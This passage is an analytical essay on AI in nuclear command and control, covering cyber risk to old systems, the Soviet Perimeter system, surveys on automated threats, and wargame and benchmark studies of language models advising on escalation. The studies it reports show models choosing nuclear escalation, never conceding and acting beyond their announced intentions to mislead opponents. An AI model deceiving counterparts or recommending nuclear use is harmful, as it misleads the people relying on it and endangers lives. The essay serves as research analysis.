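Age gives the oldest parts of NC3 some accidental protection. Until 2019, one American nuclear communication system used eight-inch floppy disks. Such equipment has few connections to other networks, and an outsider would struggle to get a copy of its software for an AI to examine. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* warns that critical infrastructure often runs on antiquated software and is now in greater danger. That warning is mainly about civilian systems such as power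 grids and dams, which are usually easier to reach than a nuclear command post. It applies most directly to NC3 where old equipment has gained new connections.

Old systems are also slow to repair. Engineers must test every change to a nuclear command system thoroughly, and they cannot switch the system off in the meantime. An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) argues that AI can now search military networks for flaws continuously while repairs still have to wait for testing and maintenance, so the backlog of unrepaired flaws keeps growing. It would stop growing if the flaws ran out or repairs sped up enough.

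New systems have better prospects because their developers can use AI to search the code for flaws before anyone installs it, and can design the system so that repairs are quick. But new systems usually contain more software and more connections, and if they include AI, opponents can deceive it. Hays therefore sees the move from analogue to digital equipment as a source of both resilience and new vulnerabilities.

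*Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, from the British security institute BISI, forecasts that defenders with ample resources will have a temporary advantage, but that repairs to older systems will face bottlenecks. The major nuclear powers have the resources, but much of their equipment is old. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* recommends giving the owners of older civilian systems tools, money and expertise to protect them. A military could do the same for its own older systems, but it would have to run the AI inside its classified networks, because giving the code to an outside company would create a new risk.

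A disarming cyberattack remains unreliable even with the new capabilities. It has the same weaknesses as any other attack on command, and a routine software update may remove the flaw the attacker planned to exploit. Making a government doubt its warning systems is much easier. A government that discovers an intruder in one warning computer may no longer trust the others, even if the intruder only wanted to read messages. This is especially likely because most American NC3 systems also support conventional operations, so an intruder may have had no interest in nuclear weapons.

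The Small Wars Journal article concludes that militaries should prepare to keep operating with intruders inside their networks. This supports keeping some simple nuclear command links that share no software with the main system. They would carry less information, but a launch order is short enough to send over them.

### Whether saved time stays saved

Officers who favour AI in NC3 mainly want to give leaders more time. In the earlier example of a missile attack, the president had ten minutes to decide. If AI cut three minutes from the confirmation and briefing beforehand, the president would have 13. Hays agrees that clearer warning data could allow longer discussions among more people.

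However, software cannot eliminate all of the delay, because radars cannot confirm an attack until the missiles come into view. Cutting DIU's processing limit from five seconds to two would save only three seconds. Larger savings would have to come from reducing the time people spend comparing reports, resolving contradictions and briefing the president, but people also catch errors during that work.

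Critics reply that leaders may never get to use the time they save. If an opponent's missiles took 25 minutes to arrive instead of 30, the president's 13 minutes would shrink to eight. Expectations can also shorten that time, even without a new weapon. Aides who know that the assessment takes two minutes may expect an answer sooner, and commanders may ask for the order early to leave time for failures in the launch process.

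The critics' argument is plausible, but it doesn't show that the improvement is worthless. If faster missiles are coming anyway, AI would give a president eight minutes to decide instead of five. The critics' argument is strongest where AI changes policy. A government that once planned to wait out an attack, because its warning was too slow or unreliable, might adopt launch on warning once the software seemed good enough. It would then have ten minutes to make a decision that used to have no deadline. China is the country to watch because it is building both the silos and the early-warning system that such a policy needs.

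For a state with submarines safely at sea, the most valuable improvement from AI may be keeping the submarines' radio links working after an attack, rather than speeding up warning or command. Leaders could then wait for the first explosion, or for proof that there had been none, before deciding whether to retaliate.

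## Automated retaliation and AI advice in simulated crises

A government can safely wait for proof of an attack only if it will still be able to order retaliation afterwards. Automated retaliation is one way to ensure this. It helps most when a state's command system is weak, because it removes what an opponent hopes to gain from a decapitation strike.

The larger force in the earlier example could expect to fire back only about 143 of its 285 surviving warheads because its communications are unreliable. Suppose it adds an automatic backup that works four times in five when the normal links fail. The chance that an order gets through rises from 50 to 90 per cent, and expected retaliation rises to about 257 warheads. The larger force can now expect to fire back more than the 208 warheads of the smaller force with the better command system, without building more warheads or hiding more launchers.

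The backup helps this much only if it shares no weak points with the links it replaces. It also creates a new way to start a nuclear war by mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that the machine has a one-in-a-million chance of launching wrongly on any day. Leaving it on for 30 years would carry a total risk of about 1.1 per cent. Switching it on only in crises, for 30 days in all, would cut this to 0.003 per cent, or to 0.3 per cent if mistakes are a hundred times likelier in a crisis. This is why a government might build such a system but keep it switched off until a crisis.

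### What Perimeter did

The Soviet Union built the best-known backup of this kind, Perimeter, often called Dead Hand. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, reconstructs how it fitted into Soviet command. In peacetime the forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. If the warning system raised an alarm, the top political and military leaders would hold a conference call and could send a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for a launch order but did not order a launch. The General Staff would then normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

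The preliminary command also authorised at least one reserve command post to order retaliation on its own. The post first had to confirm that nuclear explosions had occurred and that it had lost both the leadership and the General Staff's main command centre. Perimeter's rockets would then fly over the country and transmit the launch order by radio directly to the missile silos. One Soviet document suggests that the military expected only about 15 per cent of its mobile launchers to survive an attack, but thought these could still destroy 80 American targets. The plan therefore depended more on getting the order through than on saving most of the launchers.

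The rockets worked in at least one test. On 13 November 1984 American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) reports that the first was a communications rocket, which relayed a launch order from space to the second, an ICBM in Kazakhstan. Blair had interviewed Russians who designed and operated the system, and American officials confirmed key details.

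Whether a person had to decide to retaliate is still disputed. In Blair's account, a small team carried out certain mechanical steps and electronics did the rest, including detecting the explosions and the silence from the General Staff and composing the order. Podvig replied, in a discussion under the Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Dr Strangelove meets reality* (2006), that Blair had confused the rockets' ability to launch missiles without the local crews with an automatic decision to retaliate.

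Podvig's best evidence is a 1985 Communist Party document in which Oleg Belyakov, who oversaw military industry for the Central Committee, complained that nobody had paid enough attention to a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system". Under the proposal, leaders would have switched the system on in a crisis and told the adversary it was on. Belyakov would hardly have asked for such a system if Perimeter, tested the year before, had already been fully automated. Podvig concludes from the documents that the idea lacked support and that Soviet command never operated this way.

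Former Soviet officials contradicted one another about automatic triggers when an American contractor interviewed them around the end of the Cold War. In *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, Burr and Savranskaya (2009) report that General Andrian Danilevich said the Soviet Union had explored such triggers but stopped because they were too dangerous and unreliable. Several others said it had deployed one, for use only in crises. The 1985 document deserves more weight than these recollections, so Perimeter was probably a semi-automatic system with a human decision at the end. It is still unknown how much freedom the crew of the reserve post had.

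A handful of duty officers in deep spherical bunkers might have made that decision. West Hawaii Today (2012) describes a visit to the bunkers by Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on nuclear command. Nicholas Thompson, a journalist who investigated the system, told KPBS (2009) that authority would have passed to "some junior official in a bunker". That officer would have known little except that bombs had exploded and contact with Moscow had been lost.

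The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, even though a backup can deter an attack on the leadership only if the attacker knows about it. Yarynich later called the secrecy utter stupidity. George Shultz, the American secretary of state when the system entered service, was never told of it. But WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes a Wired article in which Yarynich and another developer said that the system was also meant to restrain Soviet leaders. Secrecy would not have undermined that purpose, because a leader who was sure that retaliation would follow even after his death had less reason to launch on an ambiguous alarm.

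Russia appears to have kept the system. Blair wrote in 1993 that Russia was spending heavily to modernise it, and a later Interfax report, translated in *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?* on the blog russiandefpolicy, describes it as modernised. Podvig thinks the basic command procedure has probably not changed, although Russian doctrine now mentions launching on warning as an option.

### The proposal for an American dead hand

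In August 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin published an article in War on the Rocks called "America Needs a 'Dead Hand'". It drew so much criticism that two months later Lowther wrote a clarification, *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (Lowther 2019). He explained that they had chosen a provocative title to attract readers, and that an AI-based command system was only one of the four alternatives to the existing modernisation plan they had offered.

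They worried most about "attack-time compression", meaning that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and cyberattacks might leave the president too little time to assess an attack and order a response before the command system failed. Replacing old components with newer ones might not restore enough time. Lowther thought the usual order of detecting, deciding and directing might change so that leaders decide in advance, and the system then detects the attack and directs the response. When critics said that AI makes mistakes, he answered that people do too, and that layers of safeguards had prevented disaster so far and could do so again.

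This answer is weaker than it looks because safeguards take time to work, and Lowther considered automation because time was short. Michael Depp and Paul Scharre argued in War on the Rocks in 2024 that AI often lacks the understanding of context that Stanislav Petrov used in the 1983 false alarm, and that keeping a human in the loop is not enough to make up for this, partly because of automation bias.

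Other critics cite automation failures outside the nuclear field. In 2010, automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes, before people could intervene. The market recovered, but nobody could undo a nuclear launch. An AI launch system would also share the weaknesses of AI warning software.

The risk of automated retaliation depends largely on what triggers it. The Soviet Perimeter system waited for explosions and the loss of the leadership, which are far better evidence of an attack than a radar track, and it did not have to be fast. A machine that has to respond before the warheads land must act on warning alone, which exposes it to false alarms. The United States also has less need of either kind, since it keeps submarines at sea and relay aircraft to reach them. Blair thought that it already had its own version of the Soviet system, with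 "less technical gadgetry" and more predelegation. Lowther and McGiffin have nonetheless repeated their call since.

### Are automated threats more believable?

Perimeter was a defensive system, but a state could also use automation for blackmail, because a computer would carry out even a suicidal threat. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) compares this to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Handing the launch decision to a machine is like throwing the steering wheel out of the car, because the driver can no longer swerve.

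The researchers tested the idea on people in Britain with an imaginary crisis set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and other European countries if the alliance uses missiles or strike aircraft against its troops there. In one version, Vladimir Putin keeps control of the decision to launch. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect NATO launching missiles or deploying strike aircraft.

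| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 800 | about 1,060 | 117 |
| Versions each person read | one | one | both |
| Effect of automation on the perceived chance that Russia would carry out its threat | up 12.3 points | up | none, about 39% in both versions |
| Effect on willingness to defy the threat | lower | no significant change | down about 9 points |

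In the first survey, 20 per cent of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed defying it, against 10.9 per cent of those who read the other version. Automation also raised the perceived risk of an accidental launch by over 13 points. Between 42 and 47 per cent still supported using missiles or aircraft. For the second survey, Schwartz and Horowitz removed a sentence saying a computer would make the final decision. Respondents still found the automated threat more credible, but its effect on their willingness to fight was no longer statistically significant.

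The politicians' answers are harder to explain. Automation made them more willing to back down but no more inclined to believe that Russia would fire. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have thought an automated threat would make a retreat easier to justify to voters. The effect amounts to about ten of the 117 people. In a shorter article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz write that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down, but they leave out the disagreement between the surveys.

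Participants were also told that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on, so they did not face the hardest question, which is whether to believe that it was. A real government would have to prove that its secret software was on, even though it could switch the software off at any time. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that doubt about this could weaken the threat, and they do not recommend that any state adopt such a system. Their results make automated blackmail plausible, but they are weak evidence that it would work on a cabinet.

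### Language models as wartime leaders

Most nuclear powers say they will leave the launch decision to people. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) counts seven of the nine, including Russia, although Schwartz and Horowitz write that Russia has made no such pledge. These pledges do not cover advice, so large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could still summarise the situation for leaders and suggest what to do.

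Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) play national leaders in 21 simulated crises. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once. In each crisis, the two players led fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Every turn, both assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

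| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in which it reached the level of tactical nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Actions that matched the announced intention | 72% | 50% | 75% |
| Concessions or surrenders | none | none | none |

Payne counted tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games. This well-known figure probably overstates how often a model fired a weapon, because it includes every action ranked at or above a first limited strike, and two of those are only threats, such as targeting cities and demanding surrender. All-out war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the simulation sometimes made an action more extreme to represent accidents.

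No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing badly. The most conciliatory action any model took was to return all forces to their starting positions, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices. Opponents backed off after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions.

The models also misled each other. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time at low stakes, but at middle levels of escalation they exceeded them 70 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most with the circumstances. Without a deadline, it reached the tactical nuclear level in 17 per cent of its games and lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, it reached that level in every game and won six out of eight.

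The rules strongly influenced these results. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Threats against cities earned their full value only after someone had used a nuclear weapon. In one scenario, both players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action". A cautious player could expect to lose, as GPT-5.2 did, and no player had a population to protect. The games are good evidence that the models would pursue victory as the game defined it, with few inhibitions about nuclear weapons, but much weaker evidence of what they would advise a president who wanted above all to avoid a nuclear war.

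### The same question, five times

Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, used a simpler test with far more data. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these into 9,514 questions by changing the country the model was advising and adding sentences that raised the pressure. They put each question to eight models five times, which gave about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using either conventional or nuclear force.

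The models recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of their answers on escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Threats were far more common. The share of answers that recommended either nuclear threats or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models.

This is compatible with Payne's 95 per cent because his figure counts games, while the benchmark counts individual recommendations. His games involved about 31 choices each. If each choice independently had a 2 per cent chance of being nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include at least one use. At 8 per cent, the benchmark's lowest rate for threats and use together, about 92 per cent of games would include at least one threat or use. Choices in a real game are not independent, but the arithmetic shows how a rare recommendation can become likely over the many decisions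 in a crisis.

The answers often changed between runs, which is more worrying for anyone who wants advice. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who already favoured a nuclear threat could keep asking until the model suggested one. If the model did so one time in five, asking five times would give about a 67 per cent chance of getting that suggestion at least once.

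Even consistent advice could be bad. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers on escalation but also recommended nuclear use most often. On average, the models chose nuclear options 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of this difference may be reasonable, since countries have different doctrines, but the benchmark has no correct answers to judge it against.

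### From a game to a president's desk

Tests like these can reveal a model's tendencies before anyone relies on it, including whether its advice changes with a deadline, a different country or a second run. Governments can also use them to compare two versions of a model under identical conditions. The tests cannot show whether leaders decide better with AI advice, which would require an experiment comparing people who had the advice with people who did not. Neither study had even a human comparison group. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier wargame about the United States and China, without nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. They also caution that a model with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the basic versions they tested.

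The findings are also limited because all the models tested are older than the leading systems of late 2026. The benchmark covered GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, ERNIE 4.5, GLM-4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B. Only GPT-5.2 appears in both studies, and in both it became more willing to choose nuclear options under pressure. In the benchmark, the increase was only 4.2 percentage points when the researchers added sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike. Claude Sonnet 4 was quick to escalate in Payne's games, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, never recommended nuclear use in the benchmark. The change of model might explain the difference, but so might the change from a competitive game to single questions. Neither study establishes whether newer models are more restrained.

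Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, still wants the Pentagon to use such models, for the narrower task of estimating how an opponent might respond to each American option. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026), he rules out giving AI authority over launches or targets. In his example, the United States destroys a naval base on the Chinese island of Hainan with conventional weapons. The model might estimate a 68 per cent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases, a 20 per cent chance of no response, a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear strike on the base in Guam and a 2 per cent chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat these estimates as one input among several. Peters argues that if models can predict an opponent better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use them.

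It is difficult to test whether models can estimate these risks accurately. By ordinary statistical standards, a researcher would need about 85 comparable crises to tell reliably whether a risk that a model put at 10 per cent was really 20 per cent. Kroenig's data on crises between nuclear powers contain only 20, and they are not very comparable. Payne's games allow a partial check, because each model had to forecast its opponent's next move. Claude came close 66 per cent of the time and Gemini 51 per cent. But Gemini twice dismissed GPT-5.2's nuclear threats as bluff just before they proved real, and misjudging a threat is the error that would matter most in a crisis. The models were also predicting other language models, which may be easier or harder to predict than the Chinese leadership.

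Exploring what could happen in a crisis requires less of a model than predicting what will happen. Payne also sees a use for models that can play through thousands of crises, provided that researchers first establish where the models' reasoning differs from people's. A planner could run the Hainan example many times to look for Chinese responses that the staff had not considered. Variation between runs helps with this search, which doesn't depend on the percentages being accurate.

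## Which side can more cheaply undo the other's advantage

A lead in sensing or command lasts only until the opponent finds an affordable way to cancel it. Strategists measure this with the cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other side spends. The idea comes from Cold War debates about missile defence. If a state can build another nuclear missile for $1 million and its opponent needs a $10 million interceptor to stop it, the ratio is 10 to 1. The opponent will probably give up first unless it is much richer. If the interceptor cost only $100,000, the state building missiles could not keep up.

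In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) uses these prices to argue that AI could reverse the ratio. He works on AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, and forecasts that the country leading in AI could build military hardware for about a tenth of today's cost. But his example depends on interceptors becoming a hundred times cheaper. If they became ten times cheaper, the two sides would only break even.

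| | Interceptor | Missile | Spending needed to cancel $1 of missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prices | $10 million | $1 million | $10 |
| Leader's costs fall tenfold | $1 million | $1 million | $1 |
| Leader's costs fall a hundredfold | $100,000 | $1 million | $0.10 |
| Leader's fall a hundredfold, rival's tenfold | $100,000 | $100,000 | $1 |

The last row applies if the rival also has good AI. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of the argument, Pimpale puts the American lead over China in AI at about seven months. With a lead that short, Chinese costs would start to fall soon after American ones. But he thinks the lead could grow, because a country with better AI can use it to improve its AI faster.

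### The case for a disarming strike by the mid-2030s

Pimpale expects AI to take over most engineering work, which would lower the leader's costs while its rivals' costs stayed the same. The leader could then build satellites, underwater drones and interceptors in numbers that no country can pay for today. By the mid-2030s, these might let it destroy a rival's nuclear forces and stop any retaliatory strike. It might not have to attack, since a rival could give in if it believed the threat.

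An attacker would have to meet six requirements at the same time:

1. keep the victim from launching on warning
2. find and destroy its submarines
3. find and destroy its mobile launchers
4. destroy all its silos
5. intercept the missiles that survive
6. overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons

Pimpale thinks cost, not physics, has kept these out of reach. He expects AI to help most with finding submarines, intercepting missiles and overcoming the taboo on nuclear use, which he thinks would weaken if accurate, low-yield warheads cut the deaths from millions to tens of thousands. He is probably too optimistic about finding submarines, because a deep, slow one leaves no wake that the radar satellites he describes could detect, and his laser satellites need clear weather.

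The plan would be easiest to carry out as a surprise attack in peacetime, when the mobile launchers are in their garrisons and only a few submarines are at sea. Even that would be a gamble. If each of the first five requirements had an independent 90 per cent chance of being met, the chance of meeting all five would be only 59 per cent. To raise that to 90 per cent, each would need a chance of about 98 per cent.

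An attacker that can shoot down a few dozen missiles does not have to destroy every launcher, which is why Pimpale writes that missile defence "is what makes the whole scheme viable". Missile defence also has the best public cost estimates of any part of the scheme.

### How much cheaper AI could make a satellite

Pimpale's evidence on costs comes from the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and sales and administration another 21 or 22 per cent. Most of this spending is on desk work. Production and launch operations, which mix engineering with factory work and purchased parts, take the remaining 31 to 51 per cent.

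If AI made all the research, sales and administration free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold fall would also require production costs to drop by 68 to 80 per cent. That is conceivable, because engineering makes up much of the price of purchased parts. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to measure its orientation, can cost over $100,000 although its components may cost only a few thousand. The price is high mainly because manufacturers spread the cost of design and testing over few units. A country that built tens of thousands of satellites would get much of this saving from mass production alone, leaving less for AI to save.

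Design work may speed up sooner than Pimpale assumed. He expected AI to complete multi-day tasks independently in the early 2030s, but the best models of late 2026 already often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Physical testing is a tighter limit, and Pimpale accepts that beyond some point the AI would have to wait for people to run experiments.

Missile defence has a poor test record. *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (Lamb and Grego, 2026) reports that the United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defences over about seven decades without ever demonstrating that any of them could intercept a single long-range missile or warhead under the conditions of a nuclear attack. Cheap interceptors would allow many more tests, but the decoys in those tests would still be based on American guesses about Russian and Chinese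 ones.

Tests are also hard to hide. Pimpale considers a secret build-up because it would give the rival less time to respond, but a leader who chose secrecy would have to trust their country's survival to a less tested system.

### Interceptors for one Chinese silo field

The most ambitious defences would use interceptors in orbit to hit a missile while its motors are still burning, before it releases its warheads and decoys. Interceptors in low orbit keep moving, so at any moment most are too far away to help. According to Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, whose figures The Cipher Brief quotes, keeping one interceptor in range of a single missile requires about 950 in orbit, and dealing with ten missiles fired together requires some 9,500.

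This changes the result of Pimpale's example. At $100,000 each, 950 interceptors cost $95 million, so the side with the $1 million missile is far ahead again. The two sides would break even if each orbiting interceptor cost about $1,050.

Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, make more generous assumptions and estimate about 250 interceptors for each missile. They calculate how many interceptors the United States would need to cover the silo field at Hami in western China, which has 110 silos within about 25 kilometres of its centre. The missiles there probably burn for around 190 seconds. The number depends on how much of that time the United States needs to detect the launch, judge it a threat and release an interceptor. The figures below are for interceptors that fly at four kilometres a second. The last row applies the same method to a faster-burning missile.

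| Missile's burn time | Time before release | Interceptors in orbit | Initial cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 190 seconds | 45 seconds | 33,007 | $142 billion |
| 190 seconds | 30 seconds | 27,319 | $118 billion |
| 190 seconds | 15 seconds | 22,985 | $99 billion |
| 100 seconds | 30 seconds | about 130,000 | about $560 billion |

Cutting the delay from 45 seconds to 15 would save about 10,000 interceptors and $43 billion, so in this case better command directly replaces hardware. But 15 seconds leaves almost no time for anyone to decide, and the system might shoot at a peaceful space launch.

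China could undo that saving, and much more, by building missiles with a shorter burn. The physicist Richard Garwin estimated in 1990 that a missile with a 100-second burn would be only about 5 per cent heavier. An interceptor released after 30 seconds would then have 70 seconds to reach it instead of 160. The area an interceptor can cover grows with the square of that time, so the United States would need almost five times as many interceptors.

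These costs are also low estimates. They cover one shot at each missile, and two shots would double them. Satellites in such low orbits last about five years, so the United States would have to replace a fifth of them every year. Lair and colleagues assume a price of $1.3 million per interceptor before launch, which they call an extreme best case. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) assumes an average of $22 million per satellite, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome*. Even at a tenth of CBO's price, covering Hami would cost about $60 billion, or nearly $550 million for each Chinese missile. A missile and its silo almost certainly cost far less.

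Pimpale thinks a superpower could easily afford about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. He would be right if costs fell tenfold. At $2.2 million each, the interceptors would cost $220 billion to build and $44 billion a year to replace. For comparison, the Pentagon's regular missile defence request for 2026 was $43 billion. Enough interceptors would be in range to assign one to each of about 400 missiles fired together from the same area, or about 85 if the missiles burned for 100 seconds.

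A Falcon 9 rocket could carry 24 of the satellites that Lair and colleagues describe, so launching 100,000 would take over 4,000 flights. SpaceX's Starlink, the largest constellation today, has about 10,500 satellites. Because each satellite would last only five years, a country would have to launch at least 20,000 a year to reach 100,000. Larger rockets would reduce the number of flights. The country could lie about the constellation's purpose, but it could not hide construction on this scale.

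### Where Golden Dome stands

The American missile defence programme, Golden Dome, is so far much less ambitious than President Trump's order of January 2025, which called for a defence against all forms of missile attack, including by Russia and China. In September 2026 General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said it would first concentrate on attacks by smaller nuclear states and on "coercive decapitation". The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to finish this stage by 2028, mainly by connecting existing systems. A second stage with new technology would follow by 2035.

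The first stage is therefore partly a defence of American command, which would be difficult. Lamb and Grego describe a limited coercive strike in which Russia or China fires a dozen missiles carrying 60 warheads. The United States has 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, and Pimpale gives each a 55 per cent chance of success. If each targeted a different warhead and decoys diverted none of them, they would stop about 24 of the 60. The defence would still force an attacker to use more missiles against command posts, which would make it harder to pass the attack off as limited.

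Plans for orbiting interceptors are at an early stage. Twelve companies have passed a first round of ground tests, and flight tests begin in 2027. Guetlein told Congress that if interception from space is not affordable and scalable, "we will not produce it".

Guetlein estimates that Golden Dome will cost $185 billion over ten years, while CBO estimates $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that would carry out the whole order. About 60 per cent of CBO's figure is for 7,800 interceptors in orbit, which could engage only ten missiles at once. CBO adds that Russia or China could overwhelm the system with the forces they have now. Guetlein replied, in NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026), that outside groups simply multiply the price of old systems. He may be right about prices, but the Pentagon has refused to give CBO the briefings it would need to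 check.

Congress may not pay even the lower price. In November, a Republican-led committee cut the Golden Dome request in a draft bill and warned that the programme relied too much on a separate budget procedure (Lawrence, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*). The programme's deputy director told DefenseScoop the same week that work was continuing with money already committed (*CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*, 2026). A former Pentagon official doubts that the programme will outlast Trump's presidency (Waterman, 2026, *Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency*).

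China has moved faster than the United States, building three fields of 110, 120 and 90 silos since 2020, while the more advanced stage of Golden Dome, the US missile defense system, is due nine years from now. Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient lead in AI could develop a disarming capability in two to five years. China's silo construction took about as long, so a rival that noticed the effort early could respond before it was complete.

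### What the lagging side can do

Launchers are easier to add than warheads, since plutonium limits how many warheads China can build each year and even an empty silo can draw an attack. More submarines would be harder to counter than more silos. Lamb and Grego estimate that one Russian submarine could fire 16 missiles with about 100 warheads. If the attacker failed to find that submarine, it would need about 4,000 orbiting interceptors to stop the missiles, at 250 per missile. But submarines take years to build, so a state has to order them long before it knows whether it will need them.

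Decoys are faster and cheaper, and can work against interceptors as well as sensors. A state could launch cheap unarmed missiles with simple guidance to draw the satellites' fire. A system with only 15 seconds to react would be especially easy to fool. A state could also give each warhead its own small rocket stage, so that an interceptor arriving after the main motors burn out could destroy only one warhead. Russia tested such a design in 2017.

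Attacking the satellites may be cheapest of all. A 1990 study by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which Lair and colleagues cite, found that small ground-launched weapons had a cost advantage of about 40 to 1 over undefended interceptors in orbit. The weapons Russia and China have tested since probably cost much more than the study assumed. Russia has also deployed lasers with at least five mobile missile divisions to dazzle the satellites that look for them.

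These weapons help a state that uses them before an attack begins, but a surprise strike might leave no time to use them. The leader could also defend its constellation. *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?* (Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse, 2026) examines whether a leading country could use interceptors to keep its rivals from reaching orbit.

If the rival caught up in AI, its costs would fall too, which would remove the cause of the problem. A seven-month gap is short compared with the years it takes to build a constellation. If the gap is much larger, Pimpale thinks the lagging state might sabotage the leader's AI development, but this would work only before the leader has used its AI to build the weapons. He also considers treaties that would limit satellites, interceptors or computing power for military research. The leader would have little reason to sign without large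 concessions, since it would expect to be in a stronger position later.

### Replies that are cheap in money

In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that the effects of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, depend on whether nuclear deterrence survives. If it does, the country that wins the AI race will not rule the world. It could win wars over third countries, because nobody would start a nuclear war over them, but it could not safely invade a nuclear power. If deterrence fails, the danger is grave whoever wins.

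Goldstein and Salib think arsenals might resist AGI quite well. Nuclear weapons are old and simple, they can't be hacked directly because they aren't connected to a network, and seawater limits how far any useful signal from a submarine can travel. They accept that AGI might instead attack the systems that transmit launch orders. Their argument is weaker than the cost estimates for interceptors because it rests on general features of the weapons, and they call for more thorough analysis.

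They are more persuasive about how a frightened government would respond. It could predelegate launch authority or set up automated retaliation that someone has to keep cancelling. It could even threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own territory and cause a nuclear winter, which would make missile defence irrelevant. These measures might cost very little compared with a constellation of interceptors, but they would raise the chance of an accidental or unauthorised nuclear war, which the cost-exchange ratio leaves out.

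### When more launchers are enough

The cost of searching for mobile launchers depends mainly on the size of the search area, and hardly at all on the number of launchers in it. A satellite network that can find 100 launchers can find 1,000 for nearly the same money. Adding launchers does make the rest of the attack more expensive, because the attacker needs more warheads to strike them and more interceptors to stop missiles from those that survive.

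In the next table, the attacker strikes first and then intercepts the surviving missiles from orbit. It needs 250 interceptors for each one and pays a tenth of CBO's price. The chances of survival come from the earlier examples.

| Launcher added | Chance it survives | Extra interceptors | Cost to the attacker, besides warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silo, struck by two warheads | 4% | about 10 | $22 million |
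| Mobile launcher, 90% chance of being found | 19% | about 50 | about $100 million |
| Mobile launcher, 30% chance of being found | 73% | about 180 | about $400 million |

At these prices, an extra silo could be a bad bargain because it might cost its owner more than $22 million. A well-hidden launcher would be an excellent bargain. Better sensing reduces the launcher's value by about three-quarters, but its owner could restore the expected number of survivors with about four times as many launchers.

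China's arsenal has roughly doubled since 2019. If every new warhead had its own mobile launcher, this growth would make up for a rise in the chance of a launcher being found from 30 to about 73 per cent, and the 1,000 warheads that the Pentagon expects by 2030 would make up for a rise to about 88 per cent. But if the attacker could both find and destroy launchers 99 per cent of the time, China would need about 37 times as many launchers as it started with, which no state could build.

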